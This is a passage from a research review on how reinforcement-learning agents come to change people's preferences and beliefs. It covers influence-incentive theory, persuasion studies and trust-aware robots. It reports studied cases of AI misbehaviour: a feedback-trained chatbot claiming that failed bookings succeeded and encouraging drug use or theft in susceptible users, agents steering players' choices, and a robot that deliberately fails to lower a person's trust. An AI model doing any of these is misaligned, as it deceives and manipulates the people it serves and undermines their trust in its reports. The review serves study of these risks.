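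To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward MDP. It adds to the ordinary MDP a variable θ for the person's current outlook, which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R(s, a; θ). The transition probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

give the chance of each next state s′ together with each next outlook θ′. An action can therefore change how the person will judge later actions. Each outlook can also judge what the agent does at times when the person has a different one, just as Alice in her healthy phase had an opinion about how the assistant should treat her later requests.

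In the main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him conspiracy theories, and has his original outlook if it did nothing. The two versions of Bob score the actions as follows.

| Action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracies | −100 | +100 |

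Bob would originally want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but once converted he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every outlook the person could come to have.

A natural way to settle the matter is to score each step by the outlook that Bob has at that step and add up the scores:

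Σ_t R(s_t, a_t; θ_t)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Recommenders trained with RL maximise something similar, because each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment. If Bob starts with his original outlook, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

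The system loses 100 points once, when it offends original Bob, and then gains 100 points a step from converted Bob. If it adds up rewards over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him. Original Bob would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 in total.

### What counts as influence

To say that a system influenced Bob, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences people if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of outlooks they go through:

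P(θ_0, θ_1, … | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, … | doing nothing)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences people in this sense. Real-time reward creates one in Bob's case only when the system counts reward over three or more steps. The definition also covers good influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in algebra.

Doing nothing is harder to define for a real recommender than for Bob, because a recommender has to show something. Researchers have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with having no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different estimate of how much influence a recommender has.

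Earlier definitions were narrower. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They said that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a means to more reward, which requires a chain of arrows from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans found such a chain in recommenders, where a recommendation changes the user's interests, those interests change later clicks, and the clicks bring reward. They stress that the chain makes user tampering possible but not certain. By their definition, an agent exploits the chain only if it would have learned a different policy had recommendations not affected users' preferences.

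Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects. Suppose an agent earns reward only for acting unpredictably, and its random behaviour changes people's preferences. The agent has no instrumental control incentive, because changing those preferences earns it no extra reward, but it does have an influence incentive, because the best policy still changes people. This broader definition makes sense for someone who cares about what happens to Bob, though it is less informative about the cause. Neither kind of incentive implies that the agent intends anything. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) treat intention separately, as something that depends on an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

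### Sticking to what the person wanted at first

If the trouble comes from scoring by outlooks that the agent has changed, scoring everything by the person's initial outlook, θ_0, seems safer. Developers do roughly this when they learn a reward function from somebody once and then train an agent to maximise it. When Bob starts with his original outlook, the best policy under this scoring is to leave him alone.

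But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he later happens to doubt the theories, the system will try to convert him back, because its reward still depends on the preferences it learned earlier. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot could do the same to a patient who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Relearning the preferences every few months may not help, since the system will have kept Bob a believer and he will ask for more of the same.

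Kasirzadeh and Evans had seen a milder version of this problem in a proposal to reward recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's earlier tastes. Under that proposal, a user who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the app would still get very little political news.

Scoring an agent by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet he will hate it. A life of poetry scores highly under his initial preferences, so the assistant's best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one. Derek comes to dislike poetry and from then on scores each step at −10, but the assistant continues because only his initial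 preferences count. The objective doesn't reward the assistant for changing Derek's preferences; they change because he lives as a poet.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Bob is safe from a system with a horizon of only one or two steps, which suggests keeping agents' horizons short. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which a longer horizon matters.

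Longer training episodes make more kinds of influence possible. If changing somebody's mind takes 20 steps, an agent whose episodes last 10 steps can never learn to do it.

Influence also has more time to make up for the reward it loses at first, as it did with Bob. Suppose the agent loses 50 points once by changing a user, then gets 0.1 points more per step from the changed user. It recovers the loss after 500 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two possible outlooks, no element of chance and no way back from the changed outlook. If the agent can achieve a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than without it, then with a long enough horizon every best policy for real-time reward changes the person.

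The remaining effect is that a longer horizon can instead discourage influence, because the agent counts the points it loses later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a solid news story 5 points and a clickbait headline 8, but feels cheated by the clickbait and gives whatever comes next only 1 point. An agent that counts one step shows clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything brings 9 points, while news followed by clickbait brings 13, so an agent with a two-step horizon starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every article, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery also works over a very short horizon, because a language model can win approval with it in a single reply.

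No horizon therefore prevents every problem. If a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, its recommender may learn to promote habit-forming content instead, because that increases reward over the longer period.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender that picks one video at a time may seem short-sighted, but if it picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session, the prediction already includes the effects of what comes later. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results works like a standard RL algorithm. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as an agent that plans over the whole session. They add that accurate predictions are hard to get in practice, partly because users and content keep changing.

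Krueger and colleagues found another way for long-term incentives to enter a short-sighted system. They trained agents to maximise only their immediate reward in a game with two moves, cooperating and defecting. Defecting gained an agent half a point at once but lost it a full point on the next turn, so a short-sighted agent should always defect, and agents trained in a simple way did. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and many of these agents cooperated. Copies that happened to cooperate had better next turns, scored well and survived, so selection favoured long-term behaviour that no single copy was learning to pursue.

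An incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist. A change in the training method can reveal it, even when the reward function stays the same. In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news service.

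### Eight ways to keep score

Since no horizon removes the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that state explicitly whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Outlook that scores each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's outlook at that step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's outlook at the end | Converts Bob even if only one step counts |
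| Initial reward | The person's outlook at the start | Locks Bob in if he starts as a believer, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The outlooks the person would have had without the agent | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The outlook at that step, but the agent must not alter how outlooks develop | Forbids helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
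| Myopic reward | The current outlook, counting one step | Shows clickbait, and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every outlook the person could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive towards influence, because the agent can change the preferences by which it is evaluated. In Bob's case, one step of conspiracies is worth +100 according to the preferences he holds at the end of it. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF for language models resembles this objective, since raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. On this view, the persuasive wrong answers and flattery that RLHF can encourage are attempts to influence the rater. The comparison is somewhat strained, because it treats every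 word of a response as a separate step. If the whole response is treated as a single step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

Natural shifts reward fails with Derek because, without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet. This reward therefore scores every step by that ambition, just as initial reward does.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

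expected return of the policy, by θ ≥ expected return of doing nothing, by θ

for every outlook θ that the person could come to have. Among such policies, the agent has to choose one that cannot be improved by one outlook's scores without making it worse by another's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst result, so the agent may encourage either career. The rule does not say which.

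With Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Original Bob gives 10 points to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to any step in which it shows him a conspiracy, so every plan that includes a conspiracy is worse than inaction by his scores. The rule blocks a policy if it scores below inaction under even one outlook, including outlooks that only the agent could have produced. Converted Bob, who may never exist, could therefore block a plan to improve original Bob's reading. The rule always allows inaction, even though converted Bob scores it at −100 a step, because inaction is the standard of comparison.

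The rule's caution is easier to question in another of the researchers' examples. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives a nudge −100 points and being left alone +10. After exercising, energised Diana gives a nudge +100 and being left alone −100. This is mathematically the same problem as Bob's, so ParetoUD forbids the nudge, while real-time reward favours it once three steps are counted. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no formula that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. A fuller description of Bob and Diana might do so, but designers would have to know in advance which details affect whether influence is legitimate.

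These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose their numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real system would. The researchers also assume that the designers know every outlook a person could have and how each action would change it. Real designers know far less, and would still have to choose between the same objectives.

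### Can preferences simply become part of the state?

An RL engineer may object that none of this needs new theory. A state can include anything relevant to the reward, so the designers can add Bob's outlook to it and use one fixed reward function. "Bob, unconverted" and "Bob, converted" are then two ordinary states, like a dry floor and a wet one.

Carroll and colleagues reply that adding Bob's outlook to the state lets the designers record a reward for showing conspiracies to converted Bob, but doesn't help them choose it. If they enter +100, because that is how he feels at the time, they have chosen real-time reward, and the agent will convert him. If they enter −100, because original Bob would have hated it, they have chosen to judge by his original outlook.

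Someone might accept real-time reward and its consequence because converted Bob is perhaps better off if he really gets 100 points of satisfaction at every step. This assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob. Maximising total reward can also go wrong even when all of a person's outlooks agree. Carroll and colleagues construct such a case, and their numbers would fit an assistant that can flatter its user. In an ordinary mood, the user gives 5 points to a reply without flattery and 0 to a flattering one. Flattery puts the user in a generous mood for the next reply, which then gets 25 points without flattery and 20 with it. The user prefers no flattery in both moods, but over three replies an assistant that never flatters earns 15 points, while one that flatters twice and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

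Letting original Bob state his objection more strongly, say at −10,000 points, so that the agent no longer gains by converting him, doesn't help either. Converted Bob could raise his own figure in response, and the two could keep escalating forever.

The engineer is right about the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers choose any of the objectives that score a whole course of events, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary MDP, if necessary by including the full history in the state. Standard RL methods can then in principle find the best policy, whether the designers chose to protect Bob or to convert him.

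## How much have trained agents changed what people do and believe?

An incentive to influence people matters only if an agent learns to act on it and people respond. To attribute a change in people to RL, researchers have to show that the people changed and that training on a reward produced the behaviour that changed them. Few experiments show both, and some of the largest measured effects come from chatbots that researchers simply told to persuade.

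### Steering choices in games

The clearest evidence that RL itself can steer people comes from simple laboratory games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents to push people towards choices the researchers had picked in advance. Training on live people would have taken far too long, so they fitted a neural network to the recorded choices of hundreds of players and used it in place of a person while the agents learned by trial and error. They then tested the trained agents on new people.

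In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay. It earned a reward whenever the person chose the target square. It had to place exactly 25 smileys on each square over the game, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

The agent managed this mostly by placing the other square's smileys on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing the target on a given turn has the same chance of missing a smiley on the other square, so if the agent placed all 25 on such turns, the person would find only about five. This strategy requires a good model of the person. An agent trained against the network that imitated people got that network to choose the target 76% of the time,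 but an agent trained against a basic Q-learning program got it to do so only 58% of the time.

Another game tested self-control. People pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 turns. The agent could change only the order of the symbols, and it did not see how each person was doing. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people tend to make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that concentrating for one short stretch would not be enough. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

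The last game tested trust over ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the agent. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the agent decided how much to send back. One agent was rewarded for its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

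Dezfouli and colleagues trained another agent to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the person sends 10 units, the agent receives 30 and can return 10, which leaves both with 20. If the person sends only 4, the person has 16 and the agent 12, so no repayment can close the gap. This agent therefore also made high repayments early on to encourage the person to send more. Early generosity was weak evidence of which agent a person was facing, because building trust served both agents' goals.

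The steering in these games clearly came from RL, but the games were short and the stakes were a few cents. The agents also controlled nearly everything the players could learn from, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

### Changing a partner's strategy

An agent can also learn to influence people from recordings, without practising on anyone. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, so the agent could score higher by getting the partner to pick up a plate.

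In the recorded games, some players put a plate down on a counter, and others picked up a nearby plate and delivered soup, but nobody passed a plate to a partner to get them to deliver soup. The learning algorithm gave a high Q-value to having a plate near the partner, because deliveries followed, and therefore also to putting one there. In a game with a real person, the agent left a plate beside its partner, who put down an onion and served the soup.

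In two other kitchens, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. Here Hong and colleagues added a network that estimated the partner's current strategy from recent moves. When the partner headed for the onions, the agent stood in the way until the partner went for tomatoes instead, then returned to its own work.

Ten people tested the agents. Teams scored higher with the agents trained by RL than with agents that imitated the recorded players. In the tomato kitchens, they scored highest with the agent that estimated its partner's strategy. Hong and colleagues then paired the agents from the tomato kitchens with a program that always fetched onions, and they all did about equally well. The advantage therefore seems to have come from people changing what they did rather than from the agent cooking better. Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps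 of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because every game starts with no soup ready to deliver and people may improve with practice.

A partner who fetches tomatoes because someone is blocking the onions may still prefer onions. The experiment measured a change of strategy within a 400-step game, but did not test whether people kept the new strategy in later games with someone else.

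An agent can use the same kind of knowledge to do harm. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant behaved normally towards teams of people for ten rounds, then spent 15 rounds trying to make their decisions worse. The 25 teams scored lower on average than projected from their first ten rounds. An attacker that planned with a model learned from data did more damage than one that planned with a cognitive model inspired by Guo and Yang's work. Because the comparison is with a projection, tiredness or harder questions could explain some of the drop.

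### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The researchers in these games wanted their agents to influence people, but a company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings may only want satisfied users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could teach a model. In repeated rounds, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked to users who were all simulated by other language models, and was trained on the resulting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

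Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about wanting to take drugs or commit theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. An example with invented numbers shows why the problem remained. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible users give sound advice a thumbs-up, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users give encouragement one. For every 100 users, the chatbot would receive the following approval.

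| Chatbot's behaviour | From 98 ordinary users | From 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

The best policy treats the two groups differently. The trained model did this using clues in the users' descriptions of themselves, even when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible. Targeting adds so little to total approval that a developer watching the average would hardly notice it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

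Safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

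These results show what training on approval can do to a chatbot, but the users were simulated, so the results do not measure how such a chatbot affects people. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger is real if even a small minority of users would react like the simulated ones. They cite Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers as evidence from real people, but Chandna and colleagues have since shown that its results depend partly on faulty training. The closest case in a real product is OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, which is consistent with the simulations but is not evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

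Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot to plan over as many as ten exchanges, because influencing a user may only raise the reward in later exchanges. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with planning over one or two exchanges. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is a poor test of what a better algorithm would learn.

### Chatbots told to persuade

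People change their minds after talking to chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people and tried to make some models more persuasive. One technique was reward modelling, in which a separate model learned from earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and the chatbot sent whichever of several candidate replies was predicted to be most persuasive.

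This method is close to RLHF but omits the last step, in which the chatbot's own policy learns from the predicted reward. Additional training and reward modelling raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate. Using RL to maximise the same predicted persuasiveness would not train a model to preserve accuracy unless designers also rewarded it.

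True claims do not seem to have a natural advantage in persuading people. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. These conversations could substantially raise or lower belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it, even though the AI deserved it less. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

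Chatbots also do well against human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the AI's lead over the debaters and canvassers at about 5 points. The AI also changed behaviour, raising real donations nearly three times as effectively as the canvassers.

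In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100.

In all these cases, the model's aim came from an instruction. Developers usually train commercial chatbots with RLHF before release, which may have made them better at arguing, but the experiments do not compare the same model with and without that training. They therefore provide evidence of how much conversation can influence people, but little evidence of whether RL would lead a chatbot to try to influence them.

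### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in persuasion experiments have to discuss the topic researchers choose, while ordinary users can talk about whatever they like. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to measure how much this difference matters. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment began. In one group, over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

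Everyone else used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Velez and colleagues measured opinion change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
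| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change was not statistically significant, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to 4.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who heard it:

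0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so rarity cannot fully explain the difference. The covert remarks were also short, with about 54 words in sentences that named basic income in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. More remarks did not seem to help either, since people whose earlier chats suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people with few openings but were no more persuaded.

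The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks before. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, and 0.06 among those who had one in the last seven days. This suggests that the effect fades, although people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others in other ways.

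Some influence lasts for weeks. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view of social media to some and a balanced view to others. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations that argued against people's political views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days.

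The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But both groups trusted it equally and sent about the same number of messages, so a company that tracked only trust and use would not have noticed a problem.

Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot its aim through a hidden instruction, so RL did not produce this influence either. A chatbot trained over months to change opinions might find better methods than the researchers' restrained prompt. But training on users' approval might discourage open persuasion. When the researchers used an open-source reward model to score replies to 437 real messages, the covert replies scored clearly higher than the openly persuasive ones.

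### Recommended posts and health prompts

Recommender systems have far more opportunities to influence people than a chatbot that can do so only when a user mentions money. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them, favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Users said the political posts it chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

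These are people's reactions to particular posts, so they do not show whether anyone became more hostile over months of use. The results also can't be attributed to an agent that planned ahead, as the simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment did, since ranking by predicted engagement can favour divisive posts simply because people react to them.

Some people ask to be influenced, such as users of HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks to people who want to be more active. In a six-week trial that Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion at each opportunity, making it easy to compare people's behavior with and without one. A suggestion to walk increased steps in the next half hour by an average of 24%, or about 59 steps. The effect was much larger at the start and shrank over time.

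That trial did not use RL, but later versions of HeartSteps use it to learn when a suggestion is worth sending, and the Oralytics app does the same with prompts to brush one's teeth. A rise in walking after a prompt could come from the prompt alone, so to find out what RL adds, researchers have to compare its timing with the same prompts sent at random or on a fixed schedule. The fading effect is also a reason for the agent to withhold some prompts, since a prompt that works now may make people more likely to ignore the next.

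### Size, duration and lasting change

These effects don't share a common scale, but we can list them side by side, each with its cause and the period over which researchers measured it.

| Influence | Did RL produce it? | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden smileys | Yes | 70% chose the target, against an even split | During the game |
| Reordered symbols | Yes | 11.7 errors instead of 9.5 | During the game |
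| Cooking partner | Yes | Higher team scores | During the game |
| Open political argument | No | 21 percentage points | Immediately afterwards |
| Covert political argument | No | 1 percentage point | After eight weeks |
| Positive talk about social media | No | 0.17, then 0.10 standard deviations | At first, then three weeks later |
| Suggestions to walk | No | 24% more steps | In the next half hour |

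When RL produced the influence, researchers followed people only until the end of a game. The effects they tracked for weeks came from instructions rather than RL. Theories of influence incentives describe agents that learn from their own users over a long period. None of these experiments both studied such an agent and compared its users with similar people who did not have it.

The choices and opinions measured are also weak evidence about what people value. A player who chooses the left square has formed a belief, perhaps a wrong one, about where the smileys are. A voter who turns against basic income may have heard a new fact about its cost and still care about the same things as before. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask people what they want from their lives, work or politics, and ask again months after they stopped using the agent. They would also need a large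 sample, because the covert political effect was barely detectable among thousands of people even though Velez and colleagues knew exactly which opinion to ask about. A recommender or chatbot that changed its users as a side effect of maximising engagement could change any of their opinions, in different directions for different people, so the average might not change.

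## What happens when an agent takes people's trust into account in its plans?

An agent can estimate how much a person trusts it and choose actions partly for their effect on that trust. Researchers first proposed this to stop people from interfering with capable robots. Such planning can also lead a robot to fail on purpose, do less than its share of the work or give advice that it expects the person to reject.

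### Trust as a hidden part of the state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied people clearing a table with a robot arm. The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or stepped in and moved the object instead. The team earned the following points.

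| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot lifts the glass safely with probability p, letting it try is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. The threshold for the can is 67%, and a failed attempt at a bottle loses no points. In one of the studies, the robot could handle every object, but inexperienced people stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

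The trust-POMDP adds the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, to the state. The robot cannot see this number, so it works with probabilities for each level. It also needs to know how trust changes and how trust affects what people do. Chen and colleagues estimated both from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after every move. Their formula for the change is

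new trust = a · old trust + b + random variation

where a and b depend on what has just happened, such as the robot lifting a bottle or dropping the can. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and a failure did more damage when trust had been high.

A second formula turns trust into q, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The probability that the person lets the robot try is then

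logistic(q · points for success + (1 − q) · points for failure)

| Person's estimate q | Lets it try the bottle | Lets it try the can | Lets it try the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

An intervention is therefore evidence of low trust, especially if the robot was reaching for the glass. It is much weaker evidence if the robot was reaching for a bottle, because people's choices then hardly depend on their trust. A planning algorithm uses the two formulas to find the policy with the highest expected return, taking into account how each move affects later interventions, so the robot does not have to learn the policy by trial and error on people. The model fitted the data only slightly better than one in which people's trust never changed, partly because people differed so much from one another.

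The parcel robot could use a similar model. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as either high or low and predicts whether a person will take over or let the robot deliver on its own. In that model, trust also depends on how the robot responds after a failed delivery.

### Starting with the bottles

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a policy that ignored trust, in experiments with 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot. The policy that ignored trust started with the glass because it was the most valuable object. The trust-POMDP started with the bottles, where people were unlikely to interfere, and left the glass until last.

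Teams using the trust-POMDP scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%.

Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two policies. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so when people did let the robot with the other policy lift the glass at the start, their trust rose sharply. The trust-POMDP's advantage came from people trusting the robot when it needed their trust, and a questionnaire at the end would not have shown this.

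The robot never failed in these experiments, so more reliance was always better. The experiments are good evidence that a robot can reduce unnecessary interference by choosing the order of its work, but they did not test whether people would still step in when necessary.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues calculated the best policy for a robot that they assumed would drop the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The robot's best policy was to reach for the glass first, while trust was still low enough for the person to stop it.

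The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred that trust was already low and continued without failing on purpose. If the person did not step in, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with all three bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the person was likely to stop it.

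With the reduced bottle reward, three fake failures lose at most 0.9 points, so they are worthwhile if they reduce the chance of the robot attempting the glass by about 12 percentage points. With the original reward, they would lose up to 3 points and would have to reduce that chance by about 38 percentage points.

In 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the robot that maximised the team's score averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for the one that maximised trust. Maximising trust can make a team perform worse. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the robot failing on purpose, because the two policies also differed in other ways. No real person saw these deliberate failures.

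### Is this calibration?

Chen and colleagues say their robot calibrates trust, but its fake failures do this only if trust is a single number. Suppose the robot can lift a bottle 95% of the time and the glass 10% of the time, and a person believes it can lift any object 80% of the time. After three fake failures, the person lowers this estimate to 40%, which is closer to the robot's real success rate for the glass but further from its rate for the bottle.

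| | Real success rate | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 95% | 15 points | 55 points |
| Wine glass | 10% | 70 points | 30 points |

The person will now take the glass, which is the right decision. But they will probably also carry the bottles tomorrow, when the robot could have done it. With what Lee and See call specific trust, the person would trust the robot with bottles but not with glasses. A fake failure with a bottle can't create specific trust, because it works only if the person wrongly generalizes from the bottle to glasses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with separate trust in separate functions might be more accurate.

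Failing on purpose can therefore correct one decision about whether to rely on the robot, but it does not calibrate trust, because it leaves the person with a false belief about what the robot can do. Starting with the bottles is more defensible because those successes are real and the robot only chooses the order in which people see them. However, lifting three bottles is weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass.

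Robots can also lower trust honestly. Chen and colleagues considered failures only because their robot arm could not speak. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that robots reduce excessive trust with cues that people can see, hear or feel. A warning light that came on as the arm approached the glass would lower trust in its ability to handle the glass, but not the bottles. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) lists five strategies for adjusting trust during a single interaction, including transparency and deliberate violations of trust.

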